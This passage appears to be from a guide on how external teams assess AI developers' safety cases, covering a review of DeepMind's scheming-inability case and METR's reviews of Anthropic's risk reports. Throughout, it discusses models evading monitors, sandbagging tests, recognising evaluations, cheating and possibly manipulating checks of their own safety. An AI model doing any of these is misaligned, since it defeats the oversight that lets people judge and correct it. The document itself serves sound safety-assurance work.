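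These results suggest that games with crudely planted flaws overstate what a team would catch. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this, since training on a narrow topic can leave signs of that topic throughout a model. But crude planting can also make a flaw harder to find. Wang and colleagues found that one method of reading a model's internal activity worked better on models that the planting had damaged less. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons its way to sandbagging might be easier to catch than theirs, which had learned to do it directly, or harder if it adapted to the test.

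The false-alarm rate probably carries over to real assessments better than the detection rate, because a sound test case resembles a sound real case more closely than a planted flaw resembles a natural one. Neither rate measures whether reviewers will dissent when it could lose them friends or contracts, since dissenting from a practice case carries no such risk. The sponsor could get closer to real conditions by putting one altered document into the actual assessment, if the team agreed in advance that this might happen. The sponsor would have to disclose the alteration before the team wrote its report.

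### Two teams on the same question

Another check needs no planted cases. The sponsor gives the same question and evidence to two teams that work separately, and compares their verdicts.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues had 29 teams use the same football records to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Other analysts' ratings of each method didn't account for the differences. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained them, so a sponsor couldn't have picked out the "right" team from its credentials.

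Some readers concluded that social science isn't credible. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) tested that conclusion by reanalysing the project in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* The headline range exaggerates the disagreement. The two highest estimates had very wide margins of error, 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.0 and 1.5, and no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Most teams roughly agreed on the size of the effect but split on whether the evidence established it. An assessment team faces the same kind of judgement when it has to say whether a developer's evidence establishes a claim.

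The project is also a good example of how to run the check. Each team first worked alone, then received comments from about five others who could see its method but not its result. It could then revise its analysis before everyone compared results. In the discussion, participants traced some of the disagreement to whether a team had adjusted for a player's club and league, and the organisers asked the ten teams that had adjusted for both to rerun their analyses without doing so. Two assessment teams might similarly find that they disagree only because one counts a model's harmful action as a failure even when the model reports it afterwards.

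If two teams give opposite verdicts on 30% of questions, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 15%. Agreement doesn't show that their error rate is low, because two teams can share a blind spot, and two teams that dissent from everything always agree with each other. Comparing teams can therefore supplement planted cases but not replace them.

The sponsor should decide in advance what it will do if the teams disagree. Suppose each of two teams catches 60% of wrong claims and raises false alarms on 5% of right ones, and they make mistakes independently. If the sponsor acts when either team dissents, it catches 84% of wrong claims and raises false alarms on about 10% of right ones, so the ratio of catch rate to false-alarm rate is 8.6. If it acts only when both dissent, it catches 36% of wrong claims, but the ratio is 144. Real teams that read the same documents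 will share some mistakes, so the 84% catch rate and the ratio of 144 are too optimistic. For a claim about catastrophe, acting on either dissent is usually the better rule, at least until the teams have found the cause of their disagreement.

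## Running the assessment: from first reading to counter-case

A team that does well on planted cases still needs a procedure for assessing a real one. In April 2026, six reviewers published an unusually full account of how they assessed Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives the order of work, the staffing and the reasons for each objection. The other documented example is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which METR had much more contact with the developer than the six reviewers did.

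The reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, and for some this was their first safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop.

### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to do severe harm covertly. It used "stealth" to mean escaping overseers' notice as well as the most skilled people could. It used "basic situational awareness" to mean knowing something about what the model is, where it is running and how people oversee it, and being able to use that knowledge. If a model needs both abilities to do such harm, showing that it lacks either one is enough to show that it can't.

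DeepMind set its threshold for stealth by comparing the model with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would also need exceptional stealth to succeed.

### Separate first readings

After studying the method, each reviewer read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts and an opinion on whether the case was complete. They compared notes only afterward. The review recommends this order because people who hear a colleague's objections first tend to look for the same ones.

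Together, the reviewers had already spotted many of the problems that they spent the next six weeks working out in detail. Those with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance spotted more. A sponsor short of time should therefore make experienced readers its first priority.

At the end, the reviewers reread their first notes and found several points they had never followed up. One was that DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. Another was that the argument might not be about inability, since it relied on human overseers to catch a model with ordinary stealth. This second point became important in August, when Stephen Barrett, who had led the review, and a mostly new team tried to reuse DeepMind's case for an invented robotics company that wanted an AI coding agent. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an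 Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, concluded that DeepMind's case could be seen as a control case, which depends on the safeguards around a model. The robotics company would get the model but not DeepMind's safeguards. Teams should reread their first notes halfway through, while they still have time to act on them.

### Pinning down the claim and looking for other routes to harm

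The reviewers struggled to establish what DeepMind was claiming. According to a diagram in the paper, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the text is about harm through scheming. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment, and they listed 14 possible purposes for it. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

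They then mapped the system themselves, dividing it into eleven components, including the model's tools, memory, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind had tested only one of these, the language model itself. A deployed model might learn about its situation from its instructions, documents or earlier sessions, so a short test of the language model could understate its awareness.

The reviewers tested whether severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness by brainstorming routes to harm and developing four of them. Some were slow, such as staff handing over so much work to AI that they no longer understand their own safety systems. Others were direct, such as an engineer giving a coding agent overly broad permissions and a colleague then approving a faulty change that cuts off cloud customers. The reviewers judged that this second example could happen without either ability. It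 needn't involve scheming either, so it counts against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram but not against the narrower one in the text.

The reviewers had already read DeepMind's paper, so their list of routes was not fully independent of it. A team can avoid this by listing routes from a description of the system before it reads the safety case.

### Defeaters

Two reviewers each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters, then criticised each other's work. They published 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted ten of them, including the possibility that a model could act faster than its overseers can respond. The reviewers criticised DeepMind for neither quantifying the remaining risks for those ten nor explaining why they were acceptable.

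One of the new defeaters was that a model might do severe harm with only one of the two abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Gemini has each ability despite its poor test results, and that the chances are independent. The chance that it could do severe harm is then 1% if that requires both abilities and 19% if either is enough. The chances may not be independent, however, because DeepMind used the same kind of test for both abilities. If the model had deliberately done badly on all the tests, it could have both, so in the worst case the chance would be 10% even if harm requires both.

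#### The CrowdStrike outage as a counter-example

DeepMind's comparison with employees assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. One counterexample is enough to refute this claim, and the reviewers offered the outage of July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. The update went out through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks missed the fault, so nobody had to hide anything.

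The example is persuasive but has limits. The outage was an accident, and someone who wanted to cause one would have had to get the fault past the same checks. But checks that miss an honest mistake would probably miss a deliberate one that looked the same. The example also depends on what counts as severe. DeepMind had written elsewhere of incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and could argue that the outage falls short of that.

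The reviewers' other main example is weaker. In 2012 Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release. That is less than half of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe harm.

#### Recording a defeater

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers and designed a standard form for recording defeaters. It covers who found the defeater and how, where it applies, how serious it is, how the developer might resolve it and what risk would remain. They tried the form on two systems but have not yet tested it with other users. An entry for Harrow AI's fictional model H3 might look like this.

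| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step under challenge | H3 lacks the skill to damage safety research without reviewers noticing |
| Defeater | Staff review only 70% of H3's changes, so damage in the rest might need no special skill |
| Found by | Two team members, in the monitoring records |
| Applies to | Internal use of H3 under the current review rules |
| Severity | High, because Harrow's argument depends on this step |
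| What would resolve it | Harrow reviews every change, or shows that other checks catch damage planted in unreviewed ones |
| Remaining risk | Reviewers may still miss damage in the changes they read |
| Harrow's answer | Awaited |

A defeater's severity depends on how much the argument relies on the step it challenges. Barrett and colleagues recorded 18 defeaters for the robotics company's case. They rated the possibility that a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour as a serious problem for the inability argument, but as irrelevant to the parts of the case that rely on controls.

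### Weighing the tests

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether DeepMind's results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. This is the idea behind the likelihood ratio, but they did not calculate one because the tests overlapped and they would have had to guess the rates. Instead, they chose one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

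| DeepMind's claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

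The reviewers gave most weight to the two of the five stealth tests that measured whether the model could cover its tracks and get past a monitor. The other three partly measured different abilities, such as planning or persuasion.

Nine of the eleven awareness tests had the same basic design, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had about three distinct tests.

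An example with invented rates shows why the number of independent tests matters. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails one of these tests 95% of the time, and a model with it still fails 60% of the time because it lacks persistence or skill with tools. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks awareness by about 1.6 (0.95 ÷ 0.60). Eleven independent failures would multiply them by about 157, but three by only about 4. If the sponsor began with a 20% chance that the model had awareness, eleven failures would lower it to about 0.2%, and three to about 6%. Nearly all the apparent strength of the evidence comes from counting similar tests as separate ones.

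The two reviewers who did the grading found that it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the grades directly useful. They recommend grading only if there is time.

### Counter-cases

A counter-case is a full argument that the safety case fails. The reviewers chose the three most promising ideas from a brainstorm:

- DeepMind's tests can't establish inability. The model may have underperformed on purpose, the awareness tests were narrow, and DeepMind tested the model without the tools and memory it might have in use.
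- Human oversight may be weaker than DeepMind assumed. DeepMind didn't describe it in detail, and AI agents can produce more work than people can check. Reviewers also tire and come to trust the system.
- Testing the model is not enough. Industries such as aviation also expect evidence about how the organisation controls changes, protects its tests from tampering and resists commercial pressure.

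The reviewers argued that DeepMind, which had the burden of proof, hadn't shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm. They disputed the support for DeepMind's conclusion without arguing that the model would cause such harm.

Some of the reviewers' arguments are more informative than others. Their finding about the nine similar tests is specific to DeepMind's work, since they could not have made it if the tests had been more varied. But they also argued that tests of a model's behaviour can never provide enough assurance where severe harm is possible, because safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of about one in a billion. They may be right, but that objection applies to any developer that relies on such tests, however good its model. The third counter-case is also general, and the reviewers acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. A team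 should label each argument as specific to the case or general, so that the sponsor can tell which ones the developer could answer with better evidence.

### Did the reviewers decide the result in advance?

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They took this approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to counter the tendency of a safety case's authors to look for confirmation. But it also makes the reviewers resemble a devil's advocate, whose dissent carries no information because it is required.

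However, the reviewers' aim determined what they looked for, not necessarily what they concluded. The best evidence for this is their grades, which gave DeepMind moderate support on three of the six claims. They also praised DeepMind for stating a clear claim, designing thoughtful tests and publishing them, though such praise is easy for a critic to give. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft, which guards against factual errors if the developer uses it.

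The overall verdict was predictable. DeepMind had published its own list of unresolved defeaters, and on first reading the reviewers thought the safety case was incomplete. They held it to standards from industries with decades more experience of safety cases. They did not state in advance what would have persuaded them, though many of their defeaters come with a remedy, such as narrowing the claim or testing the model together with its tools. A sponsor will therefore probably learn more from the specific findings than from the verdict.

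A team can keep Leveson's approach for the search and assign the judgement to someone else. One member who hasn't written a counter-case can argue for the developer, and another who took no part in the search can decide which defeaters matter. Giving the team test cases with sound arguments, and the same instruction to break them, will show whether the approach produces false alarms.

### Weak points and DeepMind's response

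The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment near the end. They had to reconstruct the system model and hazard analysis, although DeepMind may have had its own versions. When something was missing, they could not tell whether DeepMind had never done it or just not published it. The reviewers thought that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing material and saved a lot of work.

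They also had to define severe harm themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They based this definition on New York's RAISE Act and a British government risk scale. Their choice is reasonable and they explained it, but a lower threshold makes a safety case easier to defeat. A sponsor should agree on such definitions with the developer in the mandate.

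It is also unclear whether DeepMind's paper should have been judged as the basis for a deployment. The September 2025 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* called the company's approach to misalignment exploratory and set no criteria for accepting the risk. But Google had cited the safety case in the document it published about Gemini 2.5 Pro's capabilities and risks. The reviewers said they were applying deployment standards, so readers can take that into account.

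Those standards would better suit a similar argument made today. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised on 17 April, adds a formal capability level for stealth and situational awareness. Google will treat a model that reaches none of the framework's levels as safe enough to develop and deploy, so a finding that a model lacks these abilities can now help clear it for release.

That revision came out ten days before the review, so it was not a reply. DeepMind does not appear to have responded in public, and the reviewers don't report any comments it made on their draft. The August paper can't serve as a response or an independent check, because Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both the paper and the review. It goes further than the review by casting doubt on whether inability arguments will still work for the most capable models after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

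### A work plan for four person-months, and one for two weeks

The plan below follows the review's procedure but allows more time for contact with the developer and adds a member who argues the developer's side. Four person-months is about 80 working days, or about seven weeks for six people working two days a week. The short version assumes four experienced people working full time for ten working days. The division of time among steps is an estimate, since the reviewers did not publish the hours for each one.

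| Step | Full plan, person-days | Two-week plan, person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the method and the system | 6 | 0 (choose people who know the method) |
| Settle the claim, the system's boundaries and the definition of harm with the developer | 6 | 4 |
| List routes to harm alone, then read the safety case alone and write down doubts | 6 | 4 |
| Develop the routes to harm | 14 | 6 (only routes that bypass the developer's main premises) |
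| Check the logic and list defeaters | 12 | 8 |
| Check the tests and other evidence | 14 | 10 (only the tests that the claim most depends on) |
| Write counter-cases | 8 | 2 (one, in outline) |
| Argue the developer's side | 4 | 1 |
| Hear the developer's answers and revise | 4 | 2 |
| Write the report | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 80 | 40 |

Under either plan, if the claim is too vague to test or the developer hasn't described the system, the team should stop after the first readings and return the case with a list of what is missing. Neither plan leaves time for the team to run its own large testing campaign.

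AI tools might save time on listing defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 defeaters that an AI system generated for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider. People had to review these by hand, and the paper explores ways to automate the review. A team on a two-week schedule could use such a list to prompt its thinking after the separate readings, but should not let the model under assessment write it. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI system inside an organisation could, in principle, manipulate checks of its own safety.

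A two-week assessment can support a dissent, because one serious flaw in a necessary step is enough to make the developer's argument fail. It can also confirm a narrow claim, such as that the developer reported a particular test accurately. It can't support agreement that the risk is low, because that requires checking every step and looking for routes to harm that the developer missed. It usually can't support a finding that the model is dangerous either, unless the team demonstrates the danger directly.

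Suppose the full assessment performs like team B in the opening section, so that when it raises no objection, the chance that a claim is wrong falls from 10% to 4.5%. If the short assessment catches half as many wrong claims, with the same false-alarm rate, the chance falls only to about 7.6%. The team should therefore list the steps it did not examine, and the developer should not describe the result as a review of its safety case.

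A team can describe the system, agree on definitions and work out possible routes to harm months before the final model exists, then spend the two-week release window checking whether new test results or changes to the system affect the argument. The sponsor should agree in advance to delay or restrict the release if the team finds a serious defeater, because a developer that hears of one on the ninth day has almost no time to fix it.

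## Writing a dissent that others can check

A team that finds a flaw has to describe it so that the developer can respond and outsiders can judge how much it matters. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Its first three reviews share almost the same format, so readers can follow how its objections changed as Anthropic's models became more capable.

### The first review, October 2025

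METR picked out 16 claims from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and rated each in three ways:

- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic realistic about how strong its evidence is?
- Adequacy of information: does Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or leave gaps it could easily fill?
- Agreement: does evidence from the report or anywhere else strongly support the claim?

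After the ratings, the reviewers listed individual objections at three levels of severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but the reviewers don't think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the key conclusion.

METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and mostly agreed with the other two, one of which was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The reviewers objected that a model might pursue a simple bad goal without writing any reasoning about it, especially if training had discouraged it from writing such reasoning. They called the issue significant, but thought Opus 4 was too limited for this to create much risk.

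METR's reviewers also recorded what they couldn't check. For example, they wrote that they could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models. They also asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. Without that information, a reviewer can only guess how severe an objection is.

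#### The internal review

Anthropic published a review by METR alongside one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team (*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Readers can compare the judgments of people who know the company well with those of people who don't work for it. But the two reviews were not independent, because METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own. An outside team should write down its objections before it reads the internal review. Otherwise, agreement between the two reviews will be weaker evidence than it appears.

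Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review may contain objections that people missed, but readers shouldn't count a developer's own model as an independent reviewer.

### Agreement with stated objections, March 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements with the case for that conclusion. It argued that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough, because a model can recognise a test and other testing had found misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. It also argued that Anthropic had provided little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

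Some of the misbehaviour came from METR's own tests. Its staff had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5. They noted beside these figures that they had used different infrastructure for the two models and had checked for cheating differently. Readers can therefore see that the increase is weak evidence of a trend.

Anthropic's case rested partly on four general claims. METR agreed or mostly agreed with three of them. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR also said it would have been less confident in its overall agreement if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

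Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR recorded how the answers changed its objections. For example, METR asked for more detail about the results of Anthropic's scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power. Anthropic disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, but that staff had looked at those and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR then lowered its objection from significant to minor. Readers can see why the rating changed, although they can't check Anthropic's answer.

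In one of its answers, Anthropic said that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability in question, but slightly more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had caught. A reviewer who recorded only one of these effects would mislead readers.

After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones, and raised its agreement with one claim from "mostly agree" to "agree". It kept both major disagreements.

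### The May 2026 review

In the review introduced in the opening section, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the evidence for it. In the updated version, METR rated five claims, some of which it had paraphrased.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not able, or very close to able, to fully automate research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
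| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would be true if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

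The second row shows the weak step. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but not that this was enough to make the risk low. Progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated ability in AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an argument for it. It said it had not investigated the point deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as weapons and cybersecurity.

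#### The staff survey

Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

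An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would both have had to choose that answer. The survey couldn't distinguish a company where nearly all staff thought the chance was 40% from one where staff thought it was negligible. METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage. It rated the small number of respondents a minor issue. That ranking makes sense, because 160 people answering the same question would have had the same problem.

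METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, based on its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It considered this a significant issue. A minor issue, in its view, was that the survey's wording might encourage reassuring answers. Anthropic had told staff that the survey would help rule its next safety level in or out, and had asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

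Five of the 16 employees did not initially choose the lowest answer. Three thought the replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

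METR had seen only summaries of the conversations, but they gave it no reason to expect that Anthropic had pressed people hard, so it rated the follow-up as a minor issue. There is a case for rating it higher, because Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied danger. If one of the other eleven had misread the question and given too low an answer, nobody would have found out. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all 16.

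Anthropic disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted this person as a negative because, it said, they were "clearly answering something different". METR rated this a significant issue and suggested a more accurate sentence: after the follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50%, and one did not directly answer.

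METR had made the same mistake in its March review, when it wrote that all five people changed their answers to negative ones. A reviewer who relies on a developer's summary will repeat its errors, so the team should ask for individual answers whenever a claim depends on a survey.

#### Accepting the conclusion on outside evidence

METR gave two main reasons for accepting that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model doing so.

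The lack of reports is evidence that Opus 4.6 didn't have this ability. Suppose the initial chance that it did was 10%, and that if it did, there was an 80% chance that someone would have publicly reported it by May. The lack of reports would then lower the 10% to about 2%. But Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it released the model in February, and METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. A team should therefore date its verdicts, giving both what it would have concluded on the day of the release decision and what it concludes now.

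The May review also shows a weakness in METR's severity scale. METR defines a critical issue by its effect on the report's key conclusion. Here it accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence, so it rated nothing critical, even though it thought Anthropic had not made its case. METR acknowledged that without that evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers weren't good enough. Someone who read only the labels could easily miss this. Giving each objection two severity ratings, one for the developer's argument and one for its conclusion, would solve the problem.

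#### What the two versions preserve

The original review listed five significant issues and four minor ones. The updated version, which assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections, lists four significant issues and three minor ones. It no longer includes the miscounted answer, which was a significant issue, or a missing word, which was a minor one. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, and Anthropic had left out "modest", which slightly overstated the result.

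METR (2026) lists the miscount among its main findings in the original executive summary, while in the updated one it reports no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. Both statements are accurate, but a casual reader would learn only from the original that Anthropic's first account of its main evidence contained an error. In an appendix to the updated review, METR reproduces both deleted objections in full and explains why it removed them. Any team that revises a dissent should do the same.

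### What each objection should contain

These reviews suggest a format for recording each objection. The team should quote the claim, because a paraphrase can drop a qualification and give the developer an easy reply. It should say whether it disputes the conclusion, the support for it, or both, and how severe each problem is. It should also list what it didn't examine, and keep the original text after the developer makes corrections.

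The team should also say what evidence would resolve its objection. METR's advice on the survey was specific enough to follow, but METR also recommended that Anthropic investigate how models behave when they recognise a test, without saying what result would be enough. A developer could do a lot of work on such a recommendation and still not know whether it had answered the objection.

Here is an entry for Harrow AI's invented model H3, based on the review gap in the earlier defeater card.

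| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "There is less than a 1% chance that H3 will covertly damage Harrow's safety research during the next six months of internal use without Harrow noticing within 14 days." Risk report, 1 February |
| Objection | Harrow's argument assumes that staff review all of H3's changes. The records show that they review 70% |
| Kind | Dissent on the support by all five members, and on the conclusion by one |
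| Severity for the argument | Critical, because the case depends on this step |
| Severity for the conclusion | Significant. Harrow's automatic checks caught all 20 accidental errors that the team traced in unreviewed changes, so four members still think the claim is probably right |
| What would settle it | Harrow plants subtle damage in 60 unreviewed changes. If its other checks catch all 60 within 14 days, the true miss rate is probably below 5% |
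| Not examined | H3's architecture, which Harrow withheld, and review records from before January |
| Later corrections | None yet. The team will add any in an appendix and leave this entry unchanged |

The objection doesn't depend on the team's reputation. Harrow can count the reviewed changes itself, and an outsider who sees only the public version can still follow the reasoning and know which test to ask for.

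### Whether a run of agreements means anything

METR agreed with Anthropic in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026 that the overall risk was low. Anthropic may have been right each time, or METR may have been going to agree regardless.

A sponsor can't tell from a few agreements alone whether a reviewer would ever dissent. Suppose, as before, that one claim in ten is wrong. A reviewer as good as team B in the opening section would agree with three claims in a row about 72% of the time, and a reviewer who never dissents would always do so. If the sponsor initially thought the two kinds of reviewer equally likely, three agreements would raise the probability that it had the kind that never dissents to only 58%.

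The ratings of individual claims are more helpful. The table counts the issues that remained after Anthropic revised its report or, in May, the issues expected to remain after it did.

| Review | Significant issues | Minor issues | Claims rated | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
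| May 2026 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Across the three reviews, METR did not rate any of the 36 claims "disagree" or any issue critical, though it flagged problems of rigour in 3 of 16 claims in the first review, 7 of 15 in the second and 3 of 5 in the third. This is partly to be expected, because Anthropic wrote most of these claims cautiously and corrected some mistakes before METR finished. Still, the reviews don't show how METR behaves when it thinks a developer is wrong about something important.

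METR wrote in May that it probably would have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. This is the best sign that it could have disagreed, because a reviewer who always approves has no reason to write that. METR also found errors that Anthropic would rather not have made, such as the miscounted answer.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR's staff would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants. These ties are a good reason to want evidence that METR can dissent, but they don't show that any particular finding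 was wrong.

#### The reviews of autumn 2026

METR published two more reviews that autumn, both of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers said they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. The heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* apparently refers to this review.

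The November review came closer to a real disagreement. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up its own research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which Anthropic makes two years of progress in one, by which time the company plans to be protecting its models better against theft and monitoring its AI development more closely. In August Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, but METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

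This finding could have practical consequences for Anthropic, so it is better evidence of independence than another list of minor issues. But "plausible" is a cautious word. METR estimated that the pace had doubled by October, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which put its estimate almost exactly on the threshold. METR may have chosen the word to describe its uncertainty accurately, though a reviewer reluctant to offend would have used it too.

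Three checks would help distinguish a sound reviewer from one that can't disagree. METR could state before its next review which results would make it rate the main claim "disagree". A sponsor could mix altered risk reports with the sound ones it gives METR, as described in the section on testing. Readers could compare METR's ratings of several developers, preferably for similar claims. If METR used "disagree" for one company and never for another with equally weak evidence, it would need to explain why.

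### Disagreement inside the team

METR's first three reviews included no statements from individual reviewers. When METR rated a claim "uncertain", readers couldn't tell whether everyone was unsure or whether half the team accepted the claim and half rejected it. More evidence may help if everyone is unsure, but if the team is split, the sponsor needs to hear both arguments.

After the November findings, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and described the investigators as her colleagues, gave a firmer view than the published review. From her reading, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold, thezvi reported. The two views may be compatible, because the review covered mid-July models and she was responding to an assessment that ran into October. But her comment appeared in a separate post, so someone who read only the review wouldn't know that one of the investigators' colleagues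 would have gone further.

#### Footnotes in intelligence estimates

US intelligence agencies give the president and other officials a joint judgement in National Intelligence Estimates, but an agency that disagrees can record its own view under its own name. For many years it did so in a footnote, and later estimates also used boxes in the main text. These dissents are the agencies' real views, unlike the artificial dissent that Daniel Graham proposed in 1974.

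The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons contains the best-known examples. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the most expertise on centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else, but agreed on other evidence that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, and found the evidence as a whole inadequate to show that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

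Investigators later found that Iraq had not restarted the programme, so the Energy Department had reached the wrong conclusion despite being right about the tubes. The State Department's bureau also made a mistake, since it shared the false belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. METR took a position similar to the Energy Department's in May, when it rejected a developer's main evidence but accepted the claim for other reasons. METR had better grounds because it had tested the model itself, but a team in this position should check the remaining evidence as carefully as the evidence it has rejected.

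Readers could easily miss these dissents, and a minority statement does little good if the summary leaves it out. The bureau's doubts about reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa appeared in an annex, far from the main discussion. The public version that the government released that month used phrases such as "most analysts" but didn't name the agencies that disagreed or give their reasons.

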